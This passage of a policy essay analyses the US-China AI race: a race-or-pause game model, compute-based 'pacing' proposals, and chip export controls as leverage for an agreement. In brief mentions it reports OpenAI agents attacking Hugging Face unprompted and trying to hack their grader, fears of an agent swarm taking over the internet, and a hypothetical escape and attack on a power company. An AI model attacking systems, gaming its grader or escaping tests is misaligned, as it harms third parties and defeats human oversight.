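| Pauses | Races | 38% | 0.28 and 0.44 | −0.09 and 0.06 |
| Races | Races | 73% | 0.47 and 0.08 | −0.13 and −0.52 |

When *C* is 1, the follower does better by racing whatever the leader does. The leader would pause if the follower did, but it can't count on that, so it races too. Both end up worse off than if they had both paused. When *C* is 5, the leader does better by pausing whatever the follower does. The follower then does better by pausing too, because 0.27 is more than 0.06.

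The follower becomes willing to join a pause when *C* reaches about 2.8, and the leader becomes willing to pause alone at about 4.3. Between those values, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the real situation. For someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is no worse than losing the race, *C* is zero, and at that value both states race.

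Widening the gap shows what successful chip controls might do. If the leader's advantage doubles to 0.2, the leader will pause alone once *C* reaches about 1.4, because it would still have a 62 percent chance of beating a follower that raced. But the follower now won't join until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A larger lead therefore makes it easier for the United States to pause but harder to get China to join.

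One of the two states in this model always builds superintelligence eventually, and does so without risk if it pauses. A "pause" is therefore not really a moratorium, and the model is better suited to comparing careful and reckless development than to evaluating a ban. The result depends on *C*, which nobody can measure. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

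Each government's belief about *C* matters more than the true value of *C*. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Under the model's assumption that both states fear a catastrophe equally, the leader should be the first to pause. But the United States is the leader, and at least in public, Trump seems less worried than Xi.

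### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy lead partly so that the United States could give up some of it to work on safety when AI became dangerous. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes the United States could get close to superintelligence without provoking a war, and that its government would care enough about safety to slow down.

A country that slows down alone can't gain more time for safety work than the length of its lead, unless slowing down also slows its rival. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead runs out after a year. The Americans have made six months of progress in that time, so they have gained six months for safety work. If they slow to three-quarters speed instead, the lead lasts two years, but they still gain only six months.

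The people calling for a slowdown want more time than that. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI, which means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to use AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of 2023.

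Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

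*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should regulate itself, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company usually has the least to lose from a limit on the pace of AI development. That is a reason to have outsiders write and enforce the limit, but it doesn't make the danger less real.

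The White House chose a milder course than a slowdown when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A slowdown might have been popular, since 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast in an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026).

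*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a way to enforce a slowdown in AI development. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts that share from 64 percent to 19 percent and uses much of the difference to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably still too short to prevent an AI takeover.

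A year is longer than most estimates of the American lead, so China would have to slow down too. Some of that might happen automatically. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If all of China's progress came from copying, the lead would never shrink. The real effect is surely smaller, since Chinese developers also make their own discoveries.

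### Whether a compute advantage makes pacing affordable

Parrack argues that the United States can pace itself because its real advantage is several years of compute, not a few months of research. If 3.5 times the compute makes a leading American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival's, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast by the same estimate, and its lead would still grow.

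Parrack also thinks that pacing might not slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Slower development could avoid some of these accidents. It would also give American laboratories time to improve their security. Without better security, China could quickly steal much of the lead.

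Compute that a laboratory doesn't use for research can still run AI workers. If China used half of its compute for research and American companies together limited themselves to the same amount, America would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. If five American companies each used that amount for research, America would have 13 times as much left.

Parrack considers three objections:

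- China might pool its compute when American companies can't. On the estimates given earlier, OpenAI alone would still have a little over twice as much as a pooled Chinese project, enough for research about 1.5 times as fast. It could slow down somewhat, but by much less than Parrack's main estimate suggests.
- The controls might fail while America was slowing down. In Rhodium Group's scenario of looser rules, the national compute ratio could fall to three. If the gap between the leading laboratories shrank in proportion, American research would be less than 10 percent faster, and there would be almost no room to slow down.
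- The United States might lose its lead by accident. Because estimates of the lag are so uncertain, a government that thought it was six months ahead might really be two months ahead. This is a good reason to slow down gradually and to test Chinese models often.

People in this debate use chip controls as an argument for slowing AI development. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies reason that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require slowing down, the United States can safely slow down only if something slows China at the same time. The controls do that without Beijing's consent. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, the best evidence of its sincerity would be accepting a binding limit on its own research.

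Hal Brands argued in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that if the United States is thinking about slowing AI development, it must also get serious about "ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint". A lead of only six months supports his argument, because controls can slow China but can't stop it from using the compute it has to catch up while the United States waits.

### Trading the lead for an agreement

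Goldstein and Salib, two academics writing in *Lawfare*, think the controls could help get that restraint. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), they argue that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI development to bring Beijing into a deal that binds both sides.

A threat like that works only if Washington is willing to hold back when China cooperates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That position makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead while both countries slow down, but it offers China little that it wants. China would have to accept limits on its research, remain under the chip ban, and trust the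 leading country to stay within its own limits.

In the race-or-pause model, with the small lead in the table, the follower joins a pause only if *C* is at least 2.8. If a deal guaranteed the loser 0.3 instead of nothing, for example by sharing the benefits of AI, the follower would join when *C* is at least about 1.7. So Washington can make a pause more attractive to Beijing by improving the outcome for the loser, even if Beijing's view of the danger doesn't change. Relaxing the controls is one way to do this, but it would also give China more compute with which to break the agreement.

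Bills in Congress such as the AI OVERWATCH Act would make limits on chip exports harder for a president to waive. That would make the limits more reliable as a barrier but less useful in a negotiation. The United States has also already used some of its leverage in trade deals.

Critics answer, as Qing Yuan did in *Qiushi*, that controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. That loss matters a lot in a trust dilemma, because each side slows down only if it expects the other to. A country that keeps tightening a chip ban while proposing mutual restraint looks as if it wants the other side to stop so that it can win.

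The talks of autumn 2026 don't fully support either view. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and the White House said they had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and on using the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements.

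An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent an accidental war. If American AI agents escaped a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't require either country to slow down.

In November, BIS filed its rule on rented computing days before Trump left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. Trump still said that month that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, which suggests that new controls do not destroy all trust. But there is no sign that China accepted limits on its AI research in exchange for relief from the controls, as one would expect if they gave America strong leverage. The two governments can evidently discuss AI accidents while fighting over chips. Agreeing to slow down would be much harder, because each would have to give something up.

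They would also need a way to verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman thought inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks wrong in 2026, because companies use the same data centres to serve customers and to do frontier research. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and how companies were using them. Smuggling and a growing supply of Huawei chips would make even counting the chips harder, so controls that push Chinese companies toward smuggled and Huawei chips could make an agreement harder to verify.

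If the United States wants to trade the controls for an agreement, it may not have long to do so. Rhodium Group estimates that even with strict enforcement, the American advantage in compute could be anywhere from fivefold to 17-fold in 2030, depending mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, and an offer to sell China more chips would then be worth very little.
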